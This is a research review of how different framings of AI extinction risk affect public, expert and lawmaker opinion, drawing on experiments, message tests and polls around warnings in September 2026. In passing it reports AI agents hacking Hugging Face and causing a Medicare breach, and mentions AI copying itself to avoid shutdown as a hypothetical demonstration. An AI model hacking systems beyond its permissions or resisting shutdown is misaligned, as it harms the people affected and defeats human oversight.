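The argument from expert opinion did worst because it cited typical expert estimates of the risk, between 0.4% and 5%, and many participants had started with a higher figure. Someone who starts at 20% should become less worried on learning that experts say 5%.

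People in an early round also saw objections below each argument. Twenty-one of the 40 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In later rounds without the objections, estimates rose overall. A scenario that persuades people in an experiment may therefore be much less persuasive in a newspaper that also prints a critic's reply.

The poll's arguments differed in the cause of the catastrophe, but all ended in extinction or disempowerment. Because severity didn't vary, the poll can't show whether people believe a near-median scenario more readily than a worst case.

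### One victim, many victims, or the reader

An author can also describe an individual victim or give statistics on the scale of the problem. Ward and colleagues compared these approaches in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons, with a version of each story for each approach. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia to read one story, and measured their concern before and after.

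Concern rose whichever story people read, but it rose slightly more (by 0.06 on the concern scale, P = 0.016) when the story had an individual victim. Participants also rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and vividness statistically accounted for nearly all of the extra concern. One chart caption mistakenly describes those stories as less vivid, but the regression results agree with the main text. The researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so it could be a sign of a well-told story rather than the reason people became more concerned.

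The most compelling of the four stories was about one person harmed by an AI-designed nerve agent. It was the closest to a rogue-actor catastrophe and the only hypothetical one, since the others came from news reports. It differed from a story about deepfakes in so many ways that its success can't be credited to the framing. Human extinction is harder to portray through one victim, because it would affect everyone and has never happened.

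*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had participants write stories about future events with themselves as the main characters. The system asks about a person's circumstances and works out how an event might affect that person's life. It then suggests the next few words as the person writes.

Two experiments tested the system, each on a topic other than AI risk. In one, with 1,007 people, some participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the other, with 894, some imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. Other participants read an expert-written story about the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

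| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but changed policy attitudes much more for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security is less polarised. But they also changed the attitude questions between experiments, which could explain some of the gap. People who already knew about science funding hardly changed their attitudes.

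The science experiment has another weakness as a test of personalisation. The expert's story, about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, differed from the story about a delayed appointment in its events as well as its main character.

A cyberattack on satellites resembles a rogue-actor scenario. Asking participants to write about daily life during a disaster would probably also suit other scenarios in which life continues but gets worse. It could be useful for gradual disempowerment, which is otherwise hard to dramatise. It seems less suited to extinction, because participants would soon have no daily life left to describe.

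### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

As extinction warnings spread in 2023, critics argued that the warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, a claim called the distraction hypothesis. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, said that prioritizing hypothetical dangers diverts resources and legislators' attention. An editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of AI destroying humanity serves technology companies' agenda and hinders regulation of the harm those companies do now.

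Attention to extinction could plausibly take time and money away from work on AI's other harms, because legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. A company might also find a law about future superintelligence much easier to accept than one about the product it sells today. But attention to extinction could instead come at the expense of subjects unrelated to AI, or it could make people more interested in everything that might go wrong with AI.

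*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how such narratives affect public opinion, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

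They asked how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four apparent effects by chance alone, so they adjusted their P values upwards.

| What extinction headlines changed | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
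|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

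Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, though the effect was weaker when the third experiment also used a ten-point scale. Five of the six results for present harms were positive, but only one of the six was statistically significant after adjustment. In that result, extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of causing present harms as well, which went against the distraction hypothesis.

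In the second experiment, people who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which supports the hypothesis. The adjusted P value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the result on that basis alone. But the drop may well have been a fluke, because the third experiment was larger and found a small change in the other direction. If the drop was real, perhaps bias and misinformation seem less serious to someone who has just read about human extinction.

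The article's title is more definite than the data justify. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which doesn't show that it never happens. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

### Can opinion data settle it?

Buolamwini's claim was mainly about competition for money and legislators' time, which rating scales measure poorly. If a committee that holds ten hearings a year on AI moved three of them from discrimination to extinction, every member could still rate discrimination as eight out of ten. Participants in an experiment can likewise express more concern about every risk, because a rating scale doesn't make them choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in some of the experiments, which forces a choice, but their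 article focuses on the ratings.

Talk of extinction could distract from AI's present harms in several ways, one of which is by changing public opinion. If voters stopped caring about biased algorithms, politicians would have less reason to act on them. The experiments suggest that reading a few headlines doesn't make people stop caring, but they can't show what years of coverage would do, or what happens when an editor has room for only one AI story and chooses one about extinction.

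Records from 2023 give more direct but mixed evidence about money and political attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the public statement on extinction risk, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In August the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth was about democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to discussing present harms.

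This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Interest in AI grew enormously that year, so spending on present harms could have risen even if the warnings diverted some of it. The strong version of the distraction hypothesis, that extinction warnings make people stop worrying about present harms, looks wrong. It is still unclear whether the warnings reduce the money and political time that present harms get.

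### People who already know the subject

Knowledgeable readers are harder to persuade. In the survey described earlier, Field also gave each AI expert one of four texts at random. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about the dangers of technology in general, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

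Field found that opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but neither the shift nor the difference between the texts was significant. Only 87 people completed this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so it could have detected only a large difference. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. One expert dismissed one of the texts as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

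A public event at Harvard may have been far more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then had a longer conversation with Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

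The rise looks larger than it was because people chose from wide ranges. A median of 50% stood for the range from 40% to 60%, and the next range up had a midpoint of 70%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Those 89 people were about half the audience, and people who attend a talk with that title are hardly typical. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results.

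Nine of the 15 audience members who said they had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so a persuasive talk could have affected how people described their earlier knowledge. Still, the pattern fits the experiments with the As-If Machine, where people with little knowledge of a topic changed most.

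Surveys that ask the same people before and after can also exaggerate an effect, because participants may guess which answer the researchers hope for. This may have contributed to an even bigger shift in *AI x-risk in the news*, where participants' concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a 0–10 scale after they read an item from *The Economist*.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried much harder to change informed people's minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in 2023 that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for evidence that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median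 worried participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to the danger after the release of GPT-4. So some of the small change in estimates came from the news rather than from the other side's arguments.

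The two groups stayed deadlocked even though each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. But the sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They said they would respond to real demonstrations of danger, such as an AI that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, so a more polished scenario would presumably have done little to persuade them.

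The sceptics and the worried group gave much closer estimates when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as AI halving the population or making life miserable. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's final figure had been more than 160 times the sceptics'. This wasn't a test of persuasion, since nobody changed their mind. But people who reject a sudden worst case may be much more willing to discuss a slower decline, so a writer who wants to reach sceptical experts could start with the slower decline.

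### Which comparisons exist

Other research on messages about AI doesn't fill the gap. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on work with 8,255 Americans, but it covers AI's effects on society in general. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) is about getting people to act rather than what they believe. The table separates comparisons of the four framings from better-tested comparisons that are only indirectly relevant to them.

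| Comparison | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control against deliberate misuse | Loose: the poll using AI Impacts' arguments | Misuse raised p(doom) slightly more |
| Loss of control against structural causes | Loose: the same poll | Mixed |
| Deliberate misuse against structural causes | Loose: the same poll | Mixed |
| Carelessness against any other cause | Almost none: one argument about poorly understood AI | Among the smallest effects |
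| Worst-case against near-median version of the same cause | None | Unknown |
| Extinction against present harms | Three large experiments by Hoes and Gilardi | No consistent sign of distraction |
| Fearful against hopeful tone | One experiment by Johanna | Fear raised perceived risk more |
| Human-like against neutral wording | One experiment by Hou and colleagues | Little or no difference |
| Individual victim against statistics | One experiment by Ward and colleagues | Slightly more concern with an individual |

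## Do extinction warnings lead the public to demand action?

People who tell a pollster they are worried about a danger may not rank it among the country's main problems, and those who do may still not sign a petition, write to a representative or change their vote because of it. Most experiments on AI risk messages measure beliefs and concern, but politicians probably respond more to how highly people rank an issue (its salience) and whether they act on it.

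Many Americans already feared extinction by AI before the warnings of September 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News survey from October 2025, in which YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can consistently hold both views and keep using chatbots, because giving them up would lose the help and leave the risk of extinction almost unchanged. Only governments or companies could reduce that risk much, so whether people press them to do so is a better test of fear than whether people use chatbots.

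Few voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction seem to make it a priority. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both, or around one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely.

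### A contest between 18 messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three co-authors tried to find out which warnings about AI would move people to act. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then surveyed 1,063 people across the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025.

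The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and people picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 such questions. A person therefore saw each message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times. A simple way to score a message is

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown.

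If people picked a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,200 times out of 3,500 and as the least compelling 500 times, it would score 0.2. If those two figures were reversed, it would score −0.2.

MaxDiff makes people choose between concerns that they might otherwise rate equally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers.

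In the MaxDiff test, jobs scored highest, children also did very well, weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. In the paper's abstract, existential risk is last "across all demographics", but in the results section it is last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

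A ranking like this shows which messages people find more compelling than others, not whether any of them persuade. Each time people pick a most compelling message, they must also pick a least compelling one, so the 18 scores average about zero however good or bad the messages are. The extinction messages could have alarmed almost everybody and still come last, and the jobs messages could have come first without changing anyone's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group, didn't compare opinions before and after, and didn't count real petitions or letters.

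Jobs may also be a weaker theme for campaigners than the score suggests. In focus groups, people cared deeply about employment but rarely thought of political action as a response to the threat to their own jobs. They often considered retraining their own responsibility.

With only three messages per theme, one low-scoring message can also noticeably lower a theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real scored very poorly. Without that message, the theme would have scored about zero.

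The four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which do public campaigning or advocacy. The paper openly argues for mobilising the public. Its authors take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to perform worse than others. But people who plan campaigns have a reason to prefer a clear answer about what to campaign on.

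### Why extinction might have come last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations, all taken from research on other subjects. One is that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message and keep their existing beliefs. Another is that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress feel unrealistic. The third is that people engage less with a danger they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to warnings about AI.

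People's reluctance to think about death is a poor explanation for the results. Messages about children did very well, even though focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose families blamed chatbots for their suicides. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about existential risk, and those weapons are hard to think about without thinking about death.

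Grasping exponential growth matters much more for following a long scenario such as *AI 2027* than for understanding a single sentence about extinction. People who underestimate how fast AI will improve should also worry less about losing their jobs to it, yet the messages about jobs did better than those about extinction.

The lack of a personal connection is the most convincing explanation. Most adults can imagine losing a job, and in the experiments with the As-If Machine, a risk felt closer when people wrote themselves into the story. But messages about children were also the second most popular among people who aren't parents, so the connection doesn't have to be very direct.

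People may consider job losses more likely than extinction. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, far more than the 27% of voters who told The Argument that extinction was likely. Or people may not see how a petition could help prevent extinction. MaxDiff can't separate these explanations, because it records which message people chose but not why.

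### The precedent of *The Day After*

In November 1983, a huge audience watched *The Day After*, a television film on the American network ABC about a nuclear war and its effects on people in and around Kansas. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that drew attention to an issue, citing a 1989 study of its effect on attitudes by the psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak. They also credit it with affecting both opinion and policy on nuclear weapons, but they give no figures, so their account doesn't show how much viewers' opinions changed or for how long.

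The film seems to count against the argument that people turn away from messages about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war felt concrete in 1983, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions remembered the Second World War. People have no comparable memory to draw on when they think about an AI takeover.

This reply is reasonable, but it leaves little of the explanation based on death, since the film reminded viewers of death for two hours. It may also overstate the role of memory. Most Americans watching in 1983 had never lived in a bombed city. The film helped them imagine one by showing farmers, doctors and students in ordinary places, and a film about AI could do the same.

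*The Day After* also reached a public that was already campaigning. In June 1982, as many as a million people had gathered in New York to call for a freeze on nuclear weapons. This makes it hard to say how much the film contributed to any later change in policy. Frightened viewers also already had a specific demand to make and a movement to join.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. In a post on X explaining the resignation, Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

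VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that two Anthropic researchers had publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

The post drew more than 150 million views in two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026). Coxon gave a round of interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take the warning seriously. Forlini suggests that the warning spread further than earlier ones partly because the public had just learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. People were also worried about jobs and the energy that data centres use.

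The posts included a worst-case outcome, a deadline, a probability and blame for companies that were racing, but hardly any scenario and no description of how AI would kill anyone. If the message spread because of the Hugging Face incident, that real event may have supplied the concrete detail the posts lacked.

Critics called such warnings hype, meant to raise the companies' valuations or to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon had already written that the warning was not a marketing stunt and that colleagues admit more fear in private than in the press. VandeHei and Allen replied that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded increasingly frightened over several months, and that these people see models before the public does.

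Someone who quits a company and accuses it of recklessness is probably not marketing it. This argument is weaker for Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic and wrote that it was trying its best. Sincere people can still be wrong, and VandeHei and Allen concede that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll from the following week, in which about half of Americans said AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

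Forlini mainly complained that Coxon offered no remedy. The post named no project to shut down or law to pass, and it included no documents showing that managers had ignored a particular danger. Forlini expected it to cause more anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz similarly called the post "vagueposting".

A warning doesn't have to include a remedy, and Coxon's post did at least identify the race between companies as the problem. Within days, Amodei was calling on the leading American companies to slow down together. But the lack of a remedy matters a great deal if the aim is to get the public to act. Coxon's readers had to work out for themselves what to ask for, whereas viewers of *The Day After* could ask for a nuclear freeze.

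### Polls before and after

Pollsters published many surveys in the following weeks, but few can be compared with earlier ones. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare and that most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The September poll also repeated a question about AI's effect on daily life that Quinnipiac had asked in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Other earlier figures come from YouGov (2026), which asked in May about the pace of AI, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

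| Subject | Before 8 September 2026 | After | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroying humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 63% at least a moderate risk (Politico, 13–15 September) | No |
| AI in daily life | 55% more harm than good (Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September) | Yes |
| Pace of AI | 71% too fast (YouGov, 9–11 May 2026) | 64% too fast (AP-NORC, published 8 October) | Similar, but different pollsters |
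| A pause | Just under two thirds in favour (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) | 48% in favour (Politico, 13–15 September) | No |

The questions in the first row differ, so the ten-point gap may not reflect a rise in fear of extinction. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call that a moderate risk and also call extinction unlikely. Differences in wording and sampling can easily produce larger gaps. For example, the Yahoo and The Argument polls, both taken before the warnings, found that 53% and 27% of respondents thought extinction likely.

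A question about concern tells us even less about how likely people think a catastrophe is, because people can be very concerned about something they consider improbable. Quinnipiac's 73% therefore doesn't mean that 73% expect a catastrophe. In Britain, YouGov asked on 10 September whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". A person who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably answer "realistic". YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry that week, but about AI's impact in general.

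Support for a pause seems to have fallen as the warnings spread, but this is probably another effect of how the questions were worded. The Future of Life Institute asked about a pause until AI is proven safe. The Politico poll offered a choice between pausing to reduce risks and continuing because of the benefits, and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

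The only matched pair in the table, Quinnipiac's question about daily life, shows almost no change. This is weak evidence that the warnings had no effect, since someone newly afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work. The larger change came earlier. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that the figure had risen 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) also found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose before September, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

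Polls that repeated the same question show how public concern changed after earlier warnings. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned. The public statement on extinction risk came out that May. When YouGov repeated the question in November, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey in late 2024 with matching wording.

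The best-known extinction warning of 2023 did not produce a lasting rise in concern about extinction, though it may have produced a short one that faded before November. The April figure may have been unusually high, because an open letter calling for a pause had been in the news for less than two weeks.

Answers to Pew's broader question followed a different pattern. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Extinction warnings and ChatGPT use both became common during that rise, so the warnings may not have caused it.

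The same difficulty is worse for September 2026. OpenAI's leaders issued warnings a few days before Coxon did. The Hugging Face attack was in the news, Amodei published an essay on slowing down, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Even if a daily survey had shown a jump on 9 September, nobody could say which of these events caused it. Comparing people who had heard of Coxon with people who hadn't would not solve the problem, because people who follow AI news probably already had different opinions.

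Even after weeks of news about AI agents and extinction, the misuse of AI by people still concerned more Americans than loss of control did. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Quinnipiac didn't specify which people, so respondents could have been thinking of terrorists, governments or the AI companies themselves. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

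### Liberals and conservatives

The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more worried than conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares a 2023 survey with one from around the time of the September warnings. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. If liberals make up 30% of adults and nobody else changed, the rise among liberals would increase the national figure by about six points.

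The warnings can't be the whole explanation, because the parties had begun to diverge before September. Rutgers' survey report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) shows that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Overall confidence hardly moved, so a poll reporting only the total would not have shown these shifts.

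President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed warnings about extinction, and voters often take their lead from politicians they support. His position may have kept conservatives' concern from rising and raised liberals' concern, but none of the surveys tested this. People can also change what they call themselves, so the liberals of 2026 are not exactly the same group as those of 2023.

How large the partisan divide looks depends on the question. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that the two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain". But in a survey from 18–21 September,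 reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

The parties differ less about regulation. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict rules for AI. A Republican may want rules to protect jobs, privacy or children but not be persuaded by warnings about extinction. A campaign focused on extinction could then lose some conservatives who would have supported the same law for another reason.

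### Did September prove the message test wrong?

The events of September undercut some claims that Trippenbach and colleagues made alongside their test. They argued that most people would dismiss extinction messages, and suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with them. More than 150 million views are hard to reconcile with that, although some surely came from people scrolling past.

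The September polls don't overturn the ranking, because none of them asked people to choose between messages. Jobs and children can be better campaign themes even when fear of extinction is widespread, and both were already true in October 2025, when the Yahoo poll and the message test took place. The ranking may have changed since then, because the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach gave people real examples of AI agents out of control. Repeating the test with the same 18 messages would show whether it has.

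The polls show broad support for action in principle. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and these surveys don't count how many people contacted a representative or changed their vote.

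Even voters who wanted to act on their fear would have trouble finding a party to support. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. A politician can ignore the public's worry at little risk if voters don't trust the opponent more.

An issue can also become important to voters suddenly. Commentators at The Argument compared AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. One of them, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, worried that it would take a crisis for the same to happen with AI. That crisis would have to be something short of extinction, such as a smaller disaster or a near miss. People might then demand protection against that kind of event, which could be quite different from the dangers described in the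 extinction warnings.

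## How do policymakers respond to each framing?

The best evidence on how lawmakers react to messages about AI comes from an experiment whose messages were not about catastrophe. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States in late 2021. Some emails told a story about AI, some offered expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. Each email also emphasised either technological competition or ethics, making six versions. Schiff and Schiff then counted who clicked on links to further material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

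Offices that received a story engaged 34% more than offices that only read about the think tank, and expert information raised engagement by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 comparison offices had responded, stories would have brought 134 responses and expert information 128. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Ethical and economic frames also did equally well.

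One of the stories Schiff and Schiff describe was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The first is roughly an incompetence story with a single victim, and the second is about a race, a common theme in structural scenarios. Legislators showed no clear preference between them. But neither story involved mass deaths, and opening a fact sheet takes much less commitment than sponsoring a bill. Some of the clicks also probably came from staff rather than the legislators themselves.

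Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond. The emails went out a year before ChatGPT was released, and many states have passed AI laws since, so the same messages might arouse less curiosity today.

### When Congress follows the public

Lawmakers may also respond to what the public is talking about. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. It tested whether a rise in public messages came before a rise in messages from Congress.

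The public influenced policymakers on AI in general and on its economic side, but not on its social and ethical implications, which included bias, human rights and safety. Schiff had hypothesized that the public would have the most influence on ethics, because people have a special stake in how AI treats them.

Congress did use the ethics frame, though, in about 28% of its messages on AI, compared with 5% of the public's. Members of Congress may have picked up the subject from campaigners, academics or one another. They sent fewer than ten messages about AI a week, so the patterns are based on little data from Congress. Schiff cautions that the method can offer only limited evidence of causation, and a single news event could have prompted messages from both groups.

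If the pattern still holds, public alarm about extinction could lead Congress to discuss AI more without discussing extinction. Campaigners who lead with jobs might do better, since jobs are an economic subject and ranked first in the comparison of 18 messages. But Schiff's data end before extinction warnings became common, and Schiff notes that "AI safety" has since become a popular frame of its own.

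### How AI becomes a partisan issue

Early state laws on AI often had support from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) examines why, using a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. It identifies four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area the issue ends up in.

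A legislator worried about biased algorithms can choose which policy area to address. A bill about police use of facial recognition would become part of an old argument about race and policing, on which the parties already have firm positions, while a bill about how insurers set prices might avoid that argument. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice "subsystem shopping". They found that it worked while AI was new and it was unclear which party owned the issue. Cooperation became harder as AI became associated with areas that one party already dominated, lobbyists became better organised, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

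The evidence probably makes the early period look more harmonious than it was. Jacobson and colleagues chose their cases from laws that passed, so bills that died in partisan fights are missing. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey.

None of the cases concerned catastrophe, but the four triggers suggest how policymakers might respond to each framing. Terrorism is already a national security issue, on which both parties want to look strong. Job losses and gradual disempowerment raise questions about taxes, unions and welfare, which the parties have argued about for generations. Carelessness raises questions about regulation and lawsuits, which they have also long disputed. Neither party is traditionally associated with extinction, which should help that framing, but its usual remedies, such as a ban or a powerful new agency, are the kind of strong measure that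 divides the parties.

### An exercise for Canadian officials

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, spent a day in Ottawa working through scenarios for 2030. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the scenarios were based on three parameters: how fast AI improves (five possible values), whether people can control it (two), and how many developers lead the field (three). The hosts chose five of the 30 possible combinations.

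| Scenario | What could go wrong | Main response suggested |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: AI in 2030 is little better than in 2026 | Criminals and terrorists misuse it | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice: strong AI, but short of human level at some key skills | Dependence, accidents, gradual disempowerment | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: rival superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
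| Hyperpower: one superintelligence that people can control | Worldwide tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
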